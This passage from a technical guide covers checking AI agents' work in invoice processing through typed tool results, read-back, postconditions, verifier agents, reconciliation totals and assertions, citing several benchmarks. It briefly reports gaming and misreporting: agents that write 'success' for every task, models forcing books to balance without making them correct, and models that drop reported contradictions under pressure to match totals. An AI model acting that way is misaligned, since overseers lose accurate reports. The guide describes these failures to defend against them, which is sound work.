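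According to the Model Context Protocol's documentation, the protocol's Kotlin library counts a call as successful if the tool leaves isError unset. A tool that catches its own exception and returns "no results" therefore reports success. The TypeScript library automatically turns any exception the tool doesn't catch into an error result, so a programmer can sometimes restore a lost signal just by deleting a broad exception handler.

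The isError field has no value for an unknown outcome. If the connection drops just after an agent requests a payment, the bank may or may not have made it. Similarly, Strands Agents' *strands.tools.mcp.mcp types*, the documentation of a toolkit for building agents, describes a "cancelled" field that confirms only that the local program stopped waiting, so the remote tool may still be running.

When it is unclear whether a payment went through, a tool that reports failure may cause the agent to retry and pay the supplier twice, while one that reports success may leave the supplier unpaid. If the tool can return a third value, "unknown," the harness can hold the invoice until it has looked up the payment at the bank. A search tool can also return "unknown" when the agent has no permission to read an archive. On critical code, Parris treats an unknown result as a failure until a person has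 checked it.

A tool can also declare an output schema, which describes the fields and data types each result must contain. The harness can then reject a result that has no amount, with almost no computation. This check can't detect a wrong value in the correct format, such as $1,540 in place of $1,450, and all the wrong values in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark had the correct format.

### Causes, fallbacks and missing jobs

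After the evening digest failures, Wu required every layer to preserve the original cause of an error. Each program can add context, as in "evening digest failed: backup provider returned an error: free quota used up." The harness can then respond to the cause. *SHIELDA* (2025) describes a system that classifies an agent's exceptions, tries a matching response such as a retry, and passes the problem to an outside controller if that doesn't work. It also logs each decision. The evidence is a case study of one coding agent, so it doesn't show how many errors such a system would catch in general.

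A fallback is safer if it is labeled. The label must be attached to the data itself, unlike in Wu's system, which recorded its switch to unfiltered mode only in a log. When an invoice shows no tax rate, for example, the agent could enter the usual rate and mark the entry "estimated." The monthly report can then include the number of estimated entries, and a sudden jump from 5 to 200 would show that something had changed in how the agent reads invoices.

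A separate program needs a list of expected jobs to detect one that never ran. Each job sends a heartbeat when it finishes, and the program raises an alarm if one doesn't arrive on time. The heartbeat should depend on the finished work, for instance by including the number of invoices in the ledger. Wu's system now also compares its list of declared jobs with the actual schedule. An early version of this comparison also repaired the schedule, but a bug made it create duplicate entries three times, so Wu now allows audits only to observe.

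The alarm also needs a route that doesn't depend on the system it monitors. During a nine-hour outage of Wu's messaging gateway, a filter for quiet hours blocked the alerts, a second monitor only wrote to a log, and a restart script reported success without checking that the gateway worked. In a 13-hour incident, the agent had saved its notes in HEARTBEAT.md, which the system treated as a control file. From then on, the model answered every message with a short acknowledgment code, which the gateway removed before delivery, so the user received nothing even though every component was running as designed. A test message that had to reach the user would have exposed both problems.

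### A completion report with three outcomes

Agents usually finish with a paragraph of prose, which can easily leave out a failed step. A completion report with fixed fields for finished, unfinished and unverified work makes that omission harder. The table shows a report for an invented batch of 48 invoices.

| Field | Invoices | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Done | 41 | Ledger entry exists and the bank lists the payment |
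| Not done | 3 | Two scans are unreadable, and one supplier is not in the records |
| Not verified | 4 | The connection to the bank dropped after the payment request |

The harness should fill in the fields from the tools' results, because an agent that writes its own status can write "success" every time, as two agent designs in AppWorld did. An invoice should count as "not verified" by default and move to "done" only when there is evidence for it. An invoice that the agent skips then stays on the list as "not verified".

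The report is easy to produce once the tools return typed results, and a person can start with the seven invoices that need attention. "Done" means only that the ledger entry and the payment both exist, so an invoice with the wrong amount would still be among the 41.

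## Reading back the result of an action

An invoice can move to "done" in that completion report only after something has looked up the payment at the bank. This kind of check is called read-back, and it catches actions that failed or only partly happened. The same name is used for a different practice, in which the agent repeats what it is about to do and waits for the person who asked for it to confirm. That catches misunderstandings, such as a payment to the wrong one of two suppliers with similar names.

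### Repeating an instruction before acting

Air traffic control relies on spoken read-backs. According to AVweb's *Misheard Mistakes*, pilots in the United States should repeat any altitude, heading or runway that a controller gives them, and the controller must make sure they repeat it correctly.

Pilots rarely make read-back errors, but controllers often miss them. In studies published in 1993 and 1996, Kim Cardosi analyzed recordings and found that pilots made errors in 1% or less of read-backs and that controllers left 40% of those errors uncorrected. Some read-backs are also incomplete, though Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix found that the share of full read-backs near airports rose from 60% in 1996 to more than 82% in 2004.

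Hospitals have adopted the practice too. In *Improving patient safety by repeating (read-back) telephone reports of critical information*, Barenfanger, Sautter and colleagues (2004) pointed to the aviation rule as a way to prevent misunderstandings when laboratories phone in critical test results. According to the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, asks staff who take an order by phone to write it down, read it back and get confirmation from the person who gave it.

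At Cincinnati Children's Hospital, doctors gave orders aloud during rounds and a resident entered them into a computer. When residents began reading each order back before entering it, the error rate in these orders fell from 9.1% to zero, according to HealthDay's *Repeat After Me* (2006). The lead author called the study small, so the true error rate with read-back may well be above zero.

Under the hospital rule, staff read back what they wrote down, not what they remember. Similarly, the harness should build the read-back from the exact values in the tool request. If the model writes the confirmation message itself, it can tell the user $1,450 and then send $1,540. A message built from the request, such as "Pay $1,540.00 to Northgate Supplies, account ending 4471, for invoice 2088", shows the user the values that will reach the bank. The airline customer whose refund went to a gift card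 could have objected if a read-back had named the gift card.

Confirming 1,000 invoices a month at 20 seconds each would take a person about five and a half hours, and people may stop reading the messages carefully. A company could ask for confirmation only when a payment is large or goes to a new account.

A correct read-back can also repeat a bad instruction. In one Pennsylvania case, a patient received two doses of the antibiotic Zosyn before the pharmacy told the nurses that it was derived from penicillin. Staff then stopped the drug. Repeating the drug's name would not have revealed the problem.

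### Why a tool's response isn't enough

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) distinguishes the response channel, which carries what the agent receives back, from the effect channel, which carries the change to the outside world. The two can disagree even when the agent and the tool both work as designed. The paper describes four ways this happens, shown here with invented invoice examples.

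| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Timeout after dispatch | The bank makes the payment, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives |
| Delayed visibility | The bank has made the payment, but its list won't show it until the next morning |
| Partial success | The ledger entry exists, but its amount field is empty |
| Stale conflict | A colleague changes the supplier's record after the agent reads it, so the agent's update fails |

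A response can confirm only the stages that the component sending it has information about. An "ok" from the payment tool may mean only that the tool accepted the request, and the transfer may still be in a queue after the bank returns "accepted." More reliable connections between these stages would reduce errors, but the company would still need to check at the final stage whether the money moved.

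### Building a check after the action

The check starts with a postcondition, a statement about the system that must be true once the action has succeeded. It should cover every field that matters. In Mansoor and colleagues' invoice example, the row must exist, carry the right invoice number and show the right amount. A check for the row alone would pass even if the amount were empty. For a payment, the postcondition could be that the bank lists exactly one transfer for the invoice, with the expected amount, currency and account number, and a status of "completed." If the postcondition required only "at least one" transfer, a double payment would pass.

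An agent can also write checks that are too shallow. *Verify by Doing* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluator that first inspected only the labels and headers of a budget workbook. A revised version read the expense and revenue cells and recalculated the totals.

The check should read the system through a different path from the one that made the change. If the check reads the payment tool's own log, a bug that logs a failed payment as "paid" can also make the check pass. The bank's transaction list is a better source. The check needs only read permission, so the harness can repeat it without risking another payment.

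The check should return true, false or unknown. It returns true if the postcondition holds and false if there is good evidence that it doesn't. If the bank's website is down or the payment could still be on its way, it returns unknown. The harness then waits and reads again, usually pausing longer each time. It can use the bank's normal processing time to decide when to stop waiting and ask a person.

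An empty search result doesn't confirm that a payment is absent, because the search may have run too early or covered the wrong dates. A record of the payment with the status "rejected" is much stronger evidence that it didn't go through. If the bank offers no such record, the harness can at least check that the bank's list of payments includes others from the same hour.

Once the harness has confirmed that the payment is absent, it can retry the action with an idempotency key, a label that lets the server recognize and discard repeats. If two requests with the same key reach the bank, the bank makes only one payment, even if the first request was delayed and arrives after the check. Without a key, the check still prevents most duplicates, but not those caused by such delays.

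The key has to stay the same across attempts. Mansoor and colleagues compute it from the agent's identity, the action's type and contents, and a time window. A retry could then get a new key if it falls in the next time window or if the model rewords the payment note. A key based on the supplier and invoice number avoids both problems. It would also prevent a second payment when the same invoice arrives twice by email, provided the bank still has the key on record.

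Mansoor and colleagues' published procedure checks the outside system only after an ambiguous response, so it doesn't catch a tool that wrongly reports success. A designer should add a check after every payment. The procedure also returns "failure" if the state is still unknown when the attempts run out, when it should return "unknown".

### The five missing payments

In the invoice example, the bank rejects five transfers, but the agent logs them as "paid." Suppose another 40 payments went through but won't appear on the bank's list until the next morning. An hour after the payment run, the list is missing 45 payments.

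A check that can return only "succeeded" or "failed" would raise 45 alarms, five of them real, for a precision of 11%. If the harness retried every missing payment without idempotency keys, it would pay 40 suppliers twice. A check that can also return "unknown" gives that result for all 45 payments and reads the list again the next morning. By then 40 payments have appeared, and the bank shows the other five as rejected.

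These five would probably fail again if retried, because the cause is something like a closed account. The harness should send them to a person with the reason the bank gave. A retry makes more sense when the connection dropped before the request reached the bank.

This check needs one lookup per payment and a second for late payments. It does not need a language model. It reduces the 30 silent errors to 25. It would not detect the nine wrong amounts, because the expected amount comes from the agent's own ledger entry.

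### How much checking before a retry helps

Mansoor and colleagues tested their method in a simulator with two tasks. In one, the agent had to create and activate a customer record and send exactly one welcome message. In the other, it had to update an invoice row, create a matching record and mark it as recorded. The simulator injected faults at three levels. At the highest level, the probability was 35% for a timeout after dispatch and 25% for delayed visibility.

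The agent ran on Gemini Flash-Lite, a small Google model. After an error, one version retried without checking, while the other checked the postcondition first and retried only if the action had not happened. Both ran with the same sequence of faults, with 25 runs for each combination of task, fault level and version.

| Task and fault level | Runs with duplicates, blind retry | Runs with duplicates, check first | Task success, blind retry | Task success, check first |
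|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer, low | 20% | 0% | 92% | 100% |
| Customer, medium | 44% | 16% | 84% | 100% |
| Customer, high | 72% | 20% | 64% | 100% |
| Invoice, low | 32% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Invoice, medium | 52% | 16% | 96% | 96% |
| Invoice, high | 76% | 20% | 96% | 100% |

Checking first reduced duplicates at every fault level, though two of the six reductions narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, both on the customer task, at low and medium faults. A success rate alone doesn't reveal duplicates. On the invoice task at high faults, the version that didn't check first succeeded in 96% of runs but duplicated an action in 76% of them.

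Even with checking, a fifth of the runs at high fault rates contained a duplicate. One likely reason is that the check sometimes read outdated information, which Mansoor and colleagues acknowledge their method can't prevent.

They also compared three versions on the customer task at medium faults, in a separate set of runs.

| Version | Task success | Runs with duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Blind retry | about 58% | about 42% |
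| Check, never retry | about 80% | about 20% |
| Check, then retry if needed | about 72% | about 28% |

Checking alone did about as well as checking plus retrying, so most of the benefit came from the check. A retry can repair a real failure, but it can also go wrong. The version that never retries has an advantage in making errors visible, since it reports any action it can't confirm.

The size of the improvement probably doesn't carry over to real systems. In the blind version, the agent was instructed to retry without checking and to leave out idempotency keys, and a typical agent may be more careful. The experiment did not measure the effect of the keys alone. It also covered only two simulated tasks and one small model, and its postconditions were written by hand for those tasks.

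### Agents that inspect the finished work

Writing a postcondition by hand is practical for payments, which all look alike. It is harder for computer-using agents, which operate ordinary desktop or phone software and may get a different task every time. Several research groups have therefore built verifier agents that decide what to inspect.

*StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) describes a desktop agent with a "finish gate." When the agent tries to finish, a separate model receives the original task and read access to the computer. It doesn't receive the agent's messages, plan or reasons for stopping, so a confident but false account can't influence it. The model has to find the file or application data that the task asked for, and a copy the agent made elsewhere doesn't count. In one run, the agent had to import 14 calendar events. The downloaded file contained all 14, but the model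 found only eight in the calendar. If the gate rejects the result, the agent tries again, for up to three rounds.

Yang and colleagues tested the system on OSWorld 2.0, a set of 108 long desktop tasks. The gate gave a final verdict on 105. It rejected only 8 of the 76 imperfect results and 1 of the 29 correct ones. These figures leave out errors that the agent repaired after an earlier rejection, so they understate what the gate caught. The gate sent the agent back to work on 28 tasks, six of which ended in full success. Without the gate, the share of tasks the agent fully completed fell from 26.9% to 23.1%, a difference of about four tasks.

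Most of the 68 imperfect results that passed contained wrong values or reasoning errors. Yang and colleagues judged that a check for missing, unsaved or misplaced work could have caught only 14 of them. To check a value, the gate has to work it out again from the source the agent used, and it tends to misread that source in the same way. Recalculating does sometimes catch an error, as in one run where the gate recalculated the status of 40 sales leads and found one that the agent had taken from an outdated record.

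In *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the verifier explores the computer or phone before listing requirements. It then checks each requirement using screenshots, files and databases. The agent's claim that it finished can suggest where to look but doesn't count as evidence. The verifier marks a requirement as met if stored data confirms it, and as unmet if two separate checks contradict it. If the evidence is inconclusive, it abstains.

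On AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks, VeriCUA reached a decision on 45% of runs when it could use only the screen and on 82% when it could also read files and databases. It wrongly accepted 3 of the 41 failed runs in both cases. In one run, the user asked for one video, but the agent recorded three clips. Two simpler verifiers accepted the run, but VeriCUA found the extra clips in the phone's storage.

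VAGEN, which Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, starts with evidence that takes less work to gather, namely the final screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions that leaves out its plans. If these are not enough, it opens earlier screenshots, and it runs commands or operates the software itself only after that. Without the tools for this last stage, a verification took about 6 steps instead of 17, but accuracy against the benchmark's test scripts fell from 83.1% to 78.5%.

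The table compares the three verifiers. The detection and false-alarm rates for VeriCUA and VAGEN follow from the accuracy, precision and related figures in their papers. VeriCUA's abstentions count as rejections.

| Verifier and tasks | Accuracy | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Added cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StateAct's gate, OSWorld 2.0 | 34% | 11% | 3% | Not reported separately |
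| VeriCUA, AndroidWorld | 91% | 92% | 12% | About 39,000 tokens and 97 seconds |
| VeriCUA, OSWorld | 80% | 86% | 29% | Not reported |
| VeriCUA, ScienceBoard (scientific software) | 86% | 95% | 40% | Not reported |
| VAGEN, OSWorld-Verified, stronger agent | 93% | about 89% | 5% | About 17 steps |
| VAGEN, OSWorld-Verified, weaker agent | 93% | about 95% | 10% | About 15 steps |

The rows can't be used to rank the verifiers, because the tasks and the definitions of an error differ. OSWorld 2.0 tasks are longer, and a result counts as imperfect if it loses any mark. VeriCUA's high detection rates come partly from rejecting work it can't confirm, which is why it also rejects 40% of the correct runs on ScienceBoard. Its detection rate was lower, about 80%, on runs in which the agent falsely claimed to have finished, and these are the errors that a company most needs the verifier to catch.

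Some apparent mistakes are errors in the official tests. VeriCUA accepted 28 OSWorld runs that the official test failed, but Sun and colleagues estimate that 18 of them had succeeded. When Cui and colleagues had people review the runs that the test scripts had failed, VAGEN's measured accuracy for the stronger agent rose from 83% to 93%. The table uses the corrected labels for VAGEN but the official ones for VeriCUA.

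Inspection by an agent takes much more computation than a database lookup. VAGEN needed about 17 steps to check tasks that took the stronger agent 28 steps. VeriCUA used more than twice as many tokens as a verifier that wrote a single test script for each task. A verifier that can operate software can also change what it is supposed to check. VeriCUA allows only a fixed list of read commands, and Cui and colleagues recommend running a verifier like theirs in an isolated environment with limited permissions.

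### What reading back misses

Reading back the result can't reveal a mistake if the agent correctly carried out the wrong action, such as paying the wrong supplier in full. If the agent repeats the details to a person before paying, that person might catch the mistake, but only if they compare the details with the invoice. An automatic check needs an expected value that doesn't come from the agent.

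Large systems often keep several copies of their data, called replicas, and an update can take time to reach all of them. A read from an outdated replica can make a completed payment look absent or a failed change look successful. For example, if a supplier's account number was correct yesterday and someone has since overwritten it, an old copy still shows the correct one. Where a system allows it, the check should read from the main copy or compare the time of the record with the time of the action.

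A correct reading can also go out of date. A bank may list a transfer as completed on Monday and return the money on Thursday because the supplier's account has closed. Checking the transfer again a week later would catch many of these returns.

Side effects are harder to check for, because a postcondition describes only what should have happened. The payment check would pass even if the agent had also changed the supplier's contact details. VeriCUA instructs the verifier not to add requirements that the task doesn't imply, which prevents some false alarms but leaves most unrequested changes unchecked. Checking exact counts catches some of them, such as the two extra video clips.

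A broader method is to save a copy of the data before the agent starts and compare it with the data afterwards. The harness can then flag every changed record that isn't one of the expected ledger entries or payments. Other people and programs may be changing the same data, so some flagged changes may not be the agent's. The comparison also can't show an email the agent sent outside the system. Finding that email, like finding rule violations, requires the log of the agent's actions.

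## Reconciling totals and counts

A reconciliation total is a sum or count that a company computes in two ways, such as from the incoming invoices and from the ledger, and the two results must agree. It can reveal the nine wrong amounts in the invoice example, which looking up each payment at the bank does not.

The method comes from the days when companies processed paper documents in batches. Before a batch of invoices went to the typists who put it on punched cards, a clerk counted the invoices, added up the amounts and wrote the results on a slip. The machine printed its own figures after processing, and staff looked for a mistake if these didn't match the slip. Batch accounting used three kinds of total:

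- A record count is the number of documents in the batch.
- A control total is the sum of a meaningful figure, such as the invoice amount.
- A hash total is the sum of identifiers, such as supplier numbers. The sum means nothing in itself, but it changes if one of the numbers does.

### A batch of five invoices

Suppose a clerk totals these invented invoices before the agent enters them.

| Invoice | Supplier number | Amount |
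|---|---|---|
| 2088 | 417 | $1,450 |
| 2089 | 302 | $620 |
| 2090 | 566 | $2,300 |
| 2091 | 417 | $880 |
| 2092 | 213 | $1,150 |
| Total | 1,915 | $6,400 |

After the agent finishes, a program computes the same totals from the ledger. The next table shows the results for several mistakes.

| Agent's mistake | Count | Control total | Hash total | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | $6,400 | 1,915 | No |
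| 2088 entered as $1,540 | 5 | $6,490 | 1,915 | Yes |
| 2089 left out | 4 | $5,780 | 1,613 | Yes |
| 2089 left out and 2091 entered twice | 5 | $6,660 | 2,030 | Yes |
| 2090 posted to supplier 561 | 5 | $6,400 | 1,910 | Yes |
| 2088 entered $90 too high and 2092 $90 too low | 5 | $6,400 | 1,915 | No |
| 2090 charged to the wrong expense account | 5 | $6,400 | 1,915 | No |

The size of a difference can help identify its cause. Swapping two neighboring digits always changes a number by a multiple of nine, so a difference of $90 suggests swapped digits. A shortfall of $620 suggests that invoice 2089 is missing.

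Errors of equal size in opposite directions cancel out in a total. Unrelated errors rarely do this, but swapping the amounts of two invoices always leaves the total unchanged. If a program has both the original list and the agent's, it can find the swap by comparing them invoice by invoice. Totals are still useful when one side supplies only a total, such as the balance on a supplier's statement. Totaling smaller batches makes errors less likely to cancel out and leaves fewer invoices to search when a total doesn't match.

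Comparing two totals does not reveal an error in their shared source. If a scanner reads the $1,150 on invoice 2092 as $7,150, and both the agent and the checking program use the scan, both arrive at the same wrong total of $12,400. Similarly, when an invoice arrives twice by email, the count of incoming files and the count of ledger entries can both include the extra copy. Counting each combination of supplier and invoice number only once on the incoming side would reveal the duplicate.

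The expected total should therefore come from a source that the agent doesn't use. A supplier's monthly statement works well because the supplier prepares it from its own records. Having a person type in 1,000 amounts instead would take almost three hours at ten seconds each. In the running example, comparing each supplier's statement with the ledger could catch the nine wrong amounts, the six omissions and duplicates, and any invoices posted to the wrong supplier. This comparison would miss invoices in the wrong expense account and the three unsupported statements in the monthly report.

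### Roll-forwards and double entry

A roll-forward checks that the opening balance plus additions minus reductions equals the closing balance. If a company owed its suppliers $18,200 at the start of the week, then entered $6,400 of new invoices and paid $9,100, it should owe $15,500 at the end. Any other figure means that a transaction is missing from the records or that something changed the balance without a transaction.

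Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, used this check on a simulated town in which 100 language-model agents earned wages and ran businesses. The change in each agent's balance had to equal the sum of its transactions, and it did in all 91 runs. Regmi and colleagues also compared two counts of the tokens (pieces of text) that the models had processed. The counts differed in 18 runs, all with the same model, because only one count included malformed outputs that the system had discarded. Fewer than 1% of that model's calls were malformed, but an exact comparison still showed the difference.

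Double-entry bookkeeping records each transaction as a debit in one account and an equal credit in another. When an agent records a $1,450 freight invoice, it adds $1,450 to freight costs and $1,450 to what the company owes. Total debits must equal total credits, so a mismatch reveals an entry with a missing side or with different amounts on the two sides. The books still balance if the agent writes $1,540 on both sides, leaves out the invoice or chooses the wrong account.

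Choosing the account can be much harder for a model than copying the amount. *Crypto Accounting Bench* (Khattab, Khattab and Ibrahem, 2026) gave 12 models 118 cryptocurrency transactions from seven organizations and asked for the full ledger entry. The models had to choose from each organization's own list of accounts, which typically had more than 500. On each model's best of three attempts, 97.8% of the amounts matched the organization's entry, but only 56.3% of the main accounts did. Some of the mismatches may be defensible, because the benchmark treats the organization's own entry as the correct answer. Still, a check on amounts alone would pass nearly all of these entries.

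A hash total of account codes would help only if someone other than the agent had already chosen the codes. In invoice processing, choosing them is often the agent's job.

### Reports that don't match the agent's own entries

An agent can also write good entries and add them up incorrectly. *FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gave six models bundles of invented invoices, bank statements, contracts and other documents. For each bundle, the model had to write the ledger entries and a balance sheet, which lists what the company owns and owes. A program then applied the model's entries to the opening balances to compute the balance sheet they implied.

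The benchmark has 710 records. In 230 of them the documents contradict each other, and the right response is to report the contradiction. The table shows how often the balance sheet was exactly right in the other 480.

| Model | Balance sheet the model reported | Balance sheet computed from its entries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46.5% | 46.3% |
| Grok-4.3 | 31.0% | 35.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.5% | 54.8% |
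| DeepSeek Chat | 6.7% | 47.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.9% | 29.2% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.3% | 30.2% |

No model got even half of the balance sheets right. For the last four models, computing the balance sheet in code would have raised the score by 26 to 41 percentage points. Newer models may add more reliably, and GPT-5 ran at a low reasoning setting. But a short program does this addition correctly every time, so there is little reason to leave it to a model.

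A small gap doesn't mean the work is right. GPT-5's two scores are almost identical, yet more than half of its balance sheets were wrong. Grok-4.3 wrote only 40% as many entries as it should have, so its balance sheets often agreed with an incomplete ledger. Comparing an agent's report with its own entries can't reveal an invoice missing from both. The computed balance sheet also doesn't show whether each entry cites the right documents. Wrong citations are a common failure, which a later section covers.

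### When pressure to balance hides an error

Tumpati and colleagues then tried showing models where their reported balance sheets disagreed with the ones computed from their entries. The harness listed the difference in each section, such as reported current assets of $48,500 when the entries gave $51,300. The model could then revise its answer once, but it received no correct values or hints about individual entries.

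When this was tested with three models on a smaller set of 143 records, the share of exact balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points, but the models became worse at reporting contradictory documents. Detection of contradictions fell by 13 points for Gemini 3 Flash, 17 for Qwen and 52 for Claude Haiku. Only 23 records contained a contradiction, so these drops amount to about 3, 4 and 12 records, and Gemini's was not statistically significant.

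Tumpati and colleagues attribute the loss in detecting contradictions to what the feedback covers. In one record, an invoice charges no sales tax because of an expired exemption certificate. The correct response is to report the conflict and leave the balance sheet empty. If the model overlooks the conflict at first, the feedback lists only differences between totals, which gives the model a reason to change its figures but no new reason to question the certificate. A second round of feedback raised Gemini's accuracy by only about three more points, while that loss grew from 13 points to 22.

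A program can correct the total without this pressure. In 45 records, Gemini's entries were right but its reported balance sheet was wrong. One revision after feedback fixed 84% of them, and choosing the best of three fresh attempts fixed 29%. Computing the balance sheet from the entries would have fixed all 45.

The harness can also look for contradictions before any balancing starts, and keep each one on record until a person resolves it. Across the six models, only 60% of attempts correctly identified an invoice whose subtotal, tax and total didn't add up, but a program can check that addition on every invoice. The success rate was 98% for bank statements with a wrong closing balance and 23%, the lowest, for claims for recoverable tax that the documents didn't support. A sum is less likely to reveal an unsupported tax claim, because detecting one depends on what the documents mean.

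Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* described AccountingBench, a 2025 test by the research company Penrose of whether models could close the books of a real business, using a year of its data. Some models forced the books to balance without making them correct.

Newer models still can't do this kind of work reliably. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 160 tasks that accounting experts had written for ten invented companies. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the grading criteria overall and 59.4% on reconciliation tasks. Every model tried each task eight times, and none got more than 2.6% of the tasks fully right every time. The tasks differ from Penrose's, so comparing the two sets of results doesn't show how much models have improved.

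A model might correctly identify a discrepancy early on and then omit or contradict it in its final ledger entry, according to Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp*. To guard against this, the harness can save each discrepancy to a separate list as soon as the agent or a program finds it, then compare the list with the finished work.

### False alarms on correct accounts

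Asking a model to check the totals can produce false alarms. *FINVERBENCH* (Panda, 2026) tested whether models could tell if a set of company accounts was consistent. It took the annual accounts of 43 large American companies and changed one figure in some copies, mostly by between 0.5% and 20%. The main comparison used 43 clean sets and 62 with an error. In nine of fourteen complete model runs, the model wrongly flagged 95–100% of the clean sets.

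The arithmetic behind these alarms was usually correct. Panda's prompt gave the models a checklist with formulas such as "cash plus receivables plus inventory equals current assets." For Cisco, those three items came to $18.2 billion, while reported current assets were $35.0 billion. The simplified accounts didn't show the other current assets, such as prepaid expenses. Of GPT-4.1's 41 false alarms, 39 came from a real difference with a harmless explanation like this one, so rechecking the arithmetic with a calculator would not have ruled them out.

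The checklist is therefore part of the problem. Panda also wrote a version that warns models not to assume that every item is visible, but did not compare the models on it. The high false-alarm rates may drop with a better prompt.

The most accurate run, with Claude Sonnet 4, caught all 62 errors and raised no false alarms. But some of the altered figures were easy to spot, such as $534.66 million in accounts that otherwise used whole millions. When Panda rounded the altered figures to match the rest, the detection rate fell to 79%, still with no false alarms. Planted errors that look different from real ones can inflate a check's measured detection rate.

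Although the check raised no false alarms in 43 cases, its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 8.2%. If 3% of accounts contained an error, and the check caught 79% of them at that false-alarm rate, about 23% of the accounts it flagged would contain an error. The result also did not carry over to two later models from the same developer, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which flagged every clean set. Companies should therefore retest this kind of check whenever they change the model.

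Panda compared the models with a program that checks 15 accounting relationships, such as whether assets equal liabilities plus equity. The program raised no false alarms, partly because Panda chose relationships that held exactly in the clean accounts. At its strictest setting, it caught 52.8% of the errors in the full benchmark. It found every mismatch between statements, such as two different figures for net income, but only 31% of errors in sums within a statement and 14% of errors in comparisons between years.

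Extending the program to check 30 relationships raised detection to 100%, but also made it flag every clean set. Like the models, the added rules wrongly treated a partial list of items as complete. For example, one rule required spending on equipment to equal all the cash used for investing, even though that total also includes acquisitions.

A rule should therefore cover only sets of items known to be complete. When items may be missing, the check can return "unknown" instead of raising an alarm. A company can use a model for relationships that code doesn't cover, but it should first measure the model's false-alarm rate on correct accounts. Panda's model runs cost roughly 1 to 5 cents for each set of accounts, so false alarms are likely to cost far more than the computation.

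### Choosing a tolerance

A tolerance is the largest difference that a check ignores. Panda measured how the rule program's detection rate changed as the tolerance grew.

| Tolerance | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 52.8% |
| 0.1% | 52.5% |
| 1% | 38.6% |
| 5% | 21.5% |
| 10% | 13.0% |
| 20% | 3.7% |

At the two strictest settings, whether the program caught an altered figure depended almost entirely on whether a rule covered it. At larger tolerances, the program missed some errors even in figures that a rule covered. It raised no false alarms at any setting, so loosening the tolerance had no benefit.

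Percentage tolerances are especially risky for large totals. If a month's invoices come to $2 million, a 1% tolerance allows a difference of up to $20,000, which may be more than any single invoice. Record counts and hash totals should match exactly. Sums of the same amounts in the same currency should too, provided the program counts in whole cents. Ordinary floating-point numbers can't store amounts such as $0.10 exactly, so totals can differ slightly even when the records agree.

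Rounded figures need a tolerance based on the rounding. If a report shows ten items in whole millions of dollars, each can be off by up to half a million, so their sum can differ from the reported total by as much as $5 million without any error. Panda's prompt included an instruction to ignore differences of one unit, which is too strict for a sum of ten items. Adding the unrounded figures, if available, avoids the problem.

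Other differences have known causes, such as bank fees and exchange rates. The program can calculate the expected fee and require the rest to match exactly, which is safer than a tolerance wide enough to cover any fee. It should also add up the differences it ignores. A $5 tolerance per invoice can hide $5,000 a month across 1,000 monthly invoices, and if most of the differences are in the same direction, they probably have a common cause.

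### Preventing a forced match

An agent told to make two totals agree can do so by changing one of them. Code outside the agent should therefore compute both totals. It should read the expected total from a source the agent can't edit, and save that total before the agent starts.

The agent also shouldn't be able to write to accounts for rounding differences, general adjustments, or suspense items, which are amounts that nobody has classified yet. If the ledger is $90 too high, an agent could move $90 into a suspense account and the totals would agree, while invoice 2088 still showed $1,540. An agent could still hide the $90 in an ordinary account such as office supplies, so the ledger should reject any entry from the agent that isn't backed by an invoice or bank transaction. A person can make the occasional legitimate adjustment.

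When a difference remains, the agent can look for the cause and propose a correction, but the completion report should show the difference until someone has explained it. For this batch, the report could read "ledger $90 above invoice total, cause unknown." If the agent finds the swapped digits, the harness can record the original difference, the corrected invoice and the new total together. A reviewer can then compare the correction with invoice 2088 and see that it accounts for the whole $90.

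## Writing assertions and invariants for agent steps

Reconciling a batch reveals an error only after the agent has entered every invoice, but an assertion can reveal some errors at the step where they happen. An assertion is a condition that a program tests at a particular point in the work, raising an alarm if the condition is false. A precondition is an assertion that must be true before an action, such as "the supplier is in the company's records" before a payment. A postcondition, the kind of assertion used in read-back, must be true after the action. An invariant must be true throughout the workflow, or at least before and after every step, such as "no two ledger entries have the same supplier and invoice number."

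### Five assertions for the invoice agent

The simplest assertions test a single field, while the most demanding need a record of everything the agent has done so far. The table ranks five assertions by how much information they need. The counts are based on two assumptions, that one of the nine wrong amounts has a misplaced decimal point, and that four of the seven wrong postings went to the wrong supplier and three to the wrong expense account.

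| Kind | Assertion | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Every entry has an invoice number, a supplier number, a date and an amount | None |
| Type and range | The amount is a positive number, at most three times the supplier's largest invoice in the past year | 1 wrong amount |
| Relation between fields | The bank account printed on the invoice matches the chosen supplier's record | 4 postings to the wrong supplier |
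| Relation between steps | Every file received leads to one ledger entry or a recorded exception, and no two entries have the same supplier and invoice number | 6 omitted or duplicated invoices |
| Order of actions | The agent marks an invoice as paid only after the bank lists the transfer as completed | 5 missing payments |

Together, the assertions catch 16 of the 30 errors and leave a residual error rate of 1.4%. They miss eight wrong amounts, the three wrong expense accounts and the three unsupported statements in the monthly report. They can also raise false alarms. An unusually large order would fail the second assertion, and a supplier that had changed banks would fail the third.

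The format check catches none of the 30 errors because they are all well formed. A range check helps only a little, because $1,540 is as plausible an amount as $1,450. A rule can tell the two apart only by using a second fact, such as a subtotal and tax that must add up to the total.

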